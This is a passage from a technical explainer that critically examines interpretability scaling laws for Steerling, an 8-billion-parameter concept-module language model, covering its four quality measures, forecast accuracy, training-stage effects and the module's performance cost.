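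This exactness applies only to the last step. The transformer below the module, which computes the activations, is as opaque as any other, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. The three parts also add up to $h$ even when the concepts are poor, because the residual absorbs every error. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the names fit the concepts.

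Steerling's 33,732 concept directions can't all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, although Madsen and colleagues argue that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own direction. The formula in the section on explaining the power law puts their mean squared overlap at 0.00021 or more, only slightly below the 0.00024 expected of random directions. The module adds a record of which direction goes with which name.

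### What the four measures capture

Each measure corresponds roughly to one of the four meanings of quality in the first section.

| Measure | What it measures | Better | Closest meaning of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in predicting which labels apply to a chunk | Lower | Decodable |
| Independence loss | Covariance between the known and unknown parts | Lower | Separated |
| Concept contribution | Share of a token's score that comes from known and unknown concepts | Higher | Used by the model |
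| Alignment | Match between a concept's name and the tokens its direction promotes, rated from 1 to 5 | Higher | Intelligible |

Concept loss is an average over all 33,732 labels, and almost none of them apply to any one chunk. In Madsen and colleagues' tests, the labelling model gave each chunk about eight. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every label the same probability, $p = 8.3/33{,}732$, would have a loss of

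$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) \approx 0.0023.$$

Steerling's published loss is 0.002. If its test text has about as many labels per chunk, that rounded figure can't show whether the model detects concepts well. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) tested an earlier version of the module with AUC, which avoids this problem, and found that detection quality stayed about the same across three model sizes.

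Independence loss compares the known part with the unknown part. It doesn't measure whether the direction for JavaScript overlaps with the one for Python, which is what separation meant in the first section. It also depends on the length of the vectors. If training halved every number in both parts, the loss would fall to a sixteenth of its value, even though the correlation between the parts stayed the same.

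Contribution sums absolute values and counts both known and unknown concepts. If known concepts add 5 to a token's score, unknown ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 8/9, or 0.89. A high value can therefore come mostly from unnamed concepts.

Steering experiments test more directly whether the model responds to its concepts. Madsen and colleagues added concept directions to the activations of a late pre-training version of Steerling, for 72 randomly chosen concepts. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. On average, steered text expressed the concept somewhat more strongly than text from a prompt that named it (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but it was much less fluent (0.97 against 1.59). Later training that included steering raised the steered text's scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for fluency. These tests used only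 8-billion-parameter models, so they don't show how steering changes with scale.

The same Mistral model that had tagged the text for the library also judged alignment, so it may share the library's mistakes. The study with human annotators did not check the model's ratings of Steerling.

### Forecasting an 8-billion-parameter model

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the module. Autoregressive models, like the other language models discussed so far, predict the next token. Diffusion models, including Steerling, learn to fill in tokens hidden during training. The models without the module, called backbones, had about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained four to six sizes at each of four compute budgets.

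They fitted each measure $m$ to training compute $C$ with a curve borrowed from work on sparse autoencoders:

$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}.$$

The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise, and $e$ is the limit in both cases. The next table gives the results for diffusion models. The values for the two smaller budgets are calculated from the fitted constants.

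| Measure | Curve at $10^{19}$ operations | Curve at $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ | Forecast for Steerling | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss | 15 | 7.1 | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Contribution | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All three forecasts were closer to the actual values than the assumption that nothing would change above the second budget. For concept loss, both the forecast and the actual value round to 0.002. Madsen and colleagues report that the two differ by less than 0.0004, but that could be a fifth of the loss.

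Steerling took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train, so the curves had to be extrapolated to about 250 times the largest budget used to fit them. The budgets used in the fit span only a 31-fold range, although Madsen and colleagues describe their experiments as covering three orders of magnitude.

They also forecast the validation loss, which for a diffusion model is the average penalty on hidden tokens. A Chinchilla-style law with a floor predicted 2.61, and a straight line on logarithmic axes predicted about 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. On the straight line, whose exponent is −0.072, the first forecast's error of 0.11 corresponds to a 1.8-fold difference in compute, and the second's error of 0.47 to a 14-fold difference. On a curve with a floor, both differences would be larger.

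The floor clearly improved the forecast, even though the data barely determined its value, which was estimated at 1.94 with a 90% interval from 0.14 to 2.47. Some of the error may come from differences in training text, since the small models learned only from web pages, while Steerling's text included rewritten web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code.

### Parameters for separation, tokens for alignment

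With a budget of $10^{20}$ operations, a developer could train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, or one with 4 billion parameters on about 4 billion tokens. A curve in compute alone gives both models the same score. Madsen and colleagues therefore also fitted each measure to parameters $P$ and tokens $D$ separately:

$$m(P,D) = e \pm \left(A_P P^{-\alpha} + A_D D^{-\beta}\right).$$

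Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameters, alignment improved mainly with tokens, and contribution depended on both. So no single way of dividing a fixed budget between parameters and tokens is best for all four measures. The larger model in the example should keep its known and unknown parts more separate, and the smaller model's directions should match their names better.

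Guide Labs' summary of the work, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), suggests that a larger model has more room for concepts and that more data makes each concept's meaning clearer. The second idea is consistent with how often the labels occur. Based on the figures above, the average concept applies to about one chunk in 4,000, or once in 460,000 tokens. It would occur about 37,000 times during the smaller model's training and about 9,000 times during the larger model's. Rare concepts would appear far less often, so extra text should matter most for them.

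Steerling's alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pre-training, then fell to 3.73 by the end, after roughly 800 billion more tokens. Under the rule about tokens, it should have kept rising. Several training settings changed over the same period, so the additional text may not have caused the fall.

A formula that treats parameters and tokens separately fit much better than one based on compute alone, but its forecasts were not better overall. It accounted for 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for compute alone. It predicted an independence loss of 0.624, but the actual loss was 1.550, two and a half times as high. Its forecast for alignment, 3.97, had nearly twice the error of the forecast from compute, while its forecast for contribution, 0.844, had slightly less error. Guide Labs reports that independence was better than predicted, but this is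 true only of the forecast from compute.

### When settings matter more than scale

Steerling's independence loss depended heavily on when the researchers measured it.

| Stage of training | Independence loss |
|---|---|
| First two thirds of pre-training | Near 0 |
| Peak in the last third | About 2.7 |
| End of pre-training | 1.91 |
| After mid-training | 1.55 |
| After training to follow instructions | 2.86 |

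The forecast was 2.16, so Steerling did better or worse than expected depending on the training stage. Madsen and colleagues used the value after mid-training, a shorter run on 150 billion tokens with more code and mathematics. This was reasonable because the small models had gone through a similar final phase. But Steerling's mid-training also changed the penalty for dependence between known concepts and the rest, so the forecast and the result came from different training objectives.

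In the small models, the closing phase lowered independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10. According to the fitted curve, 31 times more compute lowers it by a factor of only about 2. A scaling law for this measure is therefore useful only if the developer keeps the recipe fixed.

Alignment also depends on the training method. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels, a technique called teacher forcing. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, alignment reached about 3.7 when they used teacher forcing half the time throughout training, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased it out. Steerling scored 3.77 with hundreds of times more compute than that test.

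The limits of the curves are uncertain too. In four of the eight fits to compute, the limit equalled the measure's best possible value. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that performance doesn't level off enough in the small models to locate the limit. For alignment in diffusion models, the limit was 3.92 when they used compute alone and 5.0 when they used parameters and tokens. A developer who wants an alignment of 4.5 can't tell from these fits whether any amount of scale would be enough.

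The exponents also differ between the two kinds of model. For alignment, the exponent $\beta$ was 0.349 in diffusion models and 0.099 in autoregressive ones. Tenfold more compute would therefore close 55% of the remaining gap to the limit in diffusion models and 20% in autoregressive ones.

### The burden on the smallest models

The number of labels is the same in every model, so the module takes up most of a small model and very little of a large one.

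| Parameters in the backbone | Parameters with the module | Module's share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 83 million | 89% |
| 198 million | 319 million | 38% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 6.0 billion | 5% |

The smallest model also has to fit all 33,732 directions into 320 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in Steerling. Part of the improvement with size may therefore occur because the library is too large for the small models, and that part should shrink as models grow. Training small models with proportionally smaller libraries would help separate this effect from a lasting trend.

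Using one library lets researchers test every model on the same named concepts. But Madsen and colleagues published averages over the library, so their curves can't predict when a model will learn a particular concept.

Guide Labs says its results reverse the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. Earlier evidence, such as falling explanation scores for neurons, concerned everything a neuron responds to, whereas Guide Labs' list of named concepts stays fixed as the models grow. Larger models presumably learn more concepts that aren't on the list, and these end up in the unknown part or the residual. None of the four measures tests whether people can understand these additional concepts.

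Training also rewarded three of the measures. Concept loss and independence loss were part of the training objective, and another penalty raised contribution by making the unknown concepts rebuild what the known ones left out. Like next-token loss, these measures improve in larger networks, which get better at what they are trained to do. Being able to extrapolate this improvement is still useful, but the improvement is weak evidence about concepts in models trained only to predict text.

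Alignment is more surprising, since nothing in the small models' training tied a concept's direction to particular words. Steerling's mid-training included short phases that rewarded such a link, but they probably didn't inflate the result much, because alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 during mid-training.

### The price of interpretability

Ismail and colleagues described the module as imposing a fixed tax, meaning a small loss of performance that stays constant with scale. Their version had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues later tested removing the residual, using a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Contribution necessarily rose to 1, but accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 0.36 to 0.31 and validation loss stayed higher throughout. They kept the residual, so the small loss of performance in their final design depends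 partly on a channel that no concept explains.

Their scaling curves don't show whether the remaining performance penalty is constant. Adding the module changed the exponent of loss against compute from −0.060 to −0.070 in autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. If these slopes held, models with the module would improve faster and eventually overtake those without it. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the module's burden on the smallest models. But if that burden distorts the slopes, comparing them can't show how much the module hurts performance at 8 billion parameters.

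The clearest test of the module's effect on performance would compare Steerling with an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way but without the module. Madsen and colleagues instead compared it with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, and the others ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Steerling evidently works as a language model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect because the other models used different text and training methods. The compute figures also leave out the labelling. Running the 0.6-billion-parameter labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens would add roughly 2% to Steerling's training compute.

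Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that training a model to use named concepts reduces its performance only slightly, because it offers a product built on Steerling. It has released the model, so outsiders can repeat the measurements with other judges and other concepts. Checking the scaling curves would also require the smaller models, ideally trained with several random seeds and the same recipe at every size.

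In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried another form of interpretability by design, weight-sparse transformers. They forced most of a network's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do a simple task. Sparser networks were easier to interpret but less capable, and larger networks improved this trade-off. The researchers had not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling's concept module leaves the computation inside the network opaque. Weight sparsity makes that computation easier to follow but doesn't supply a library of named concepts.
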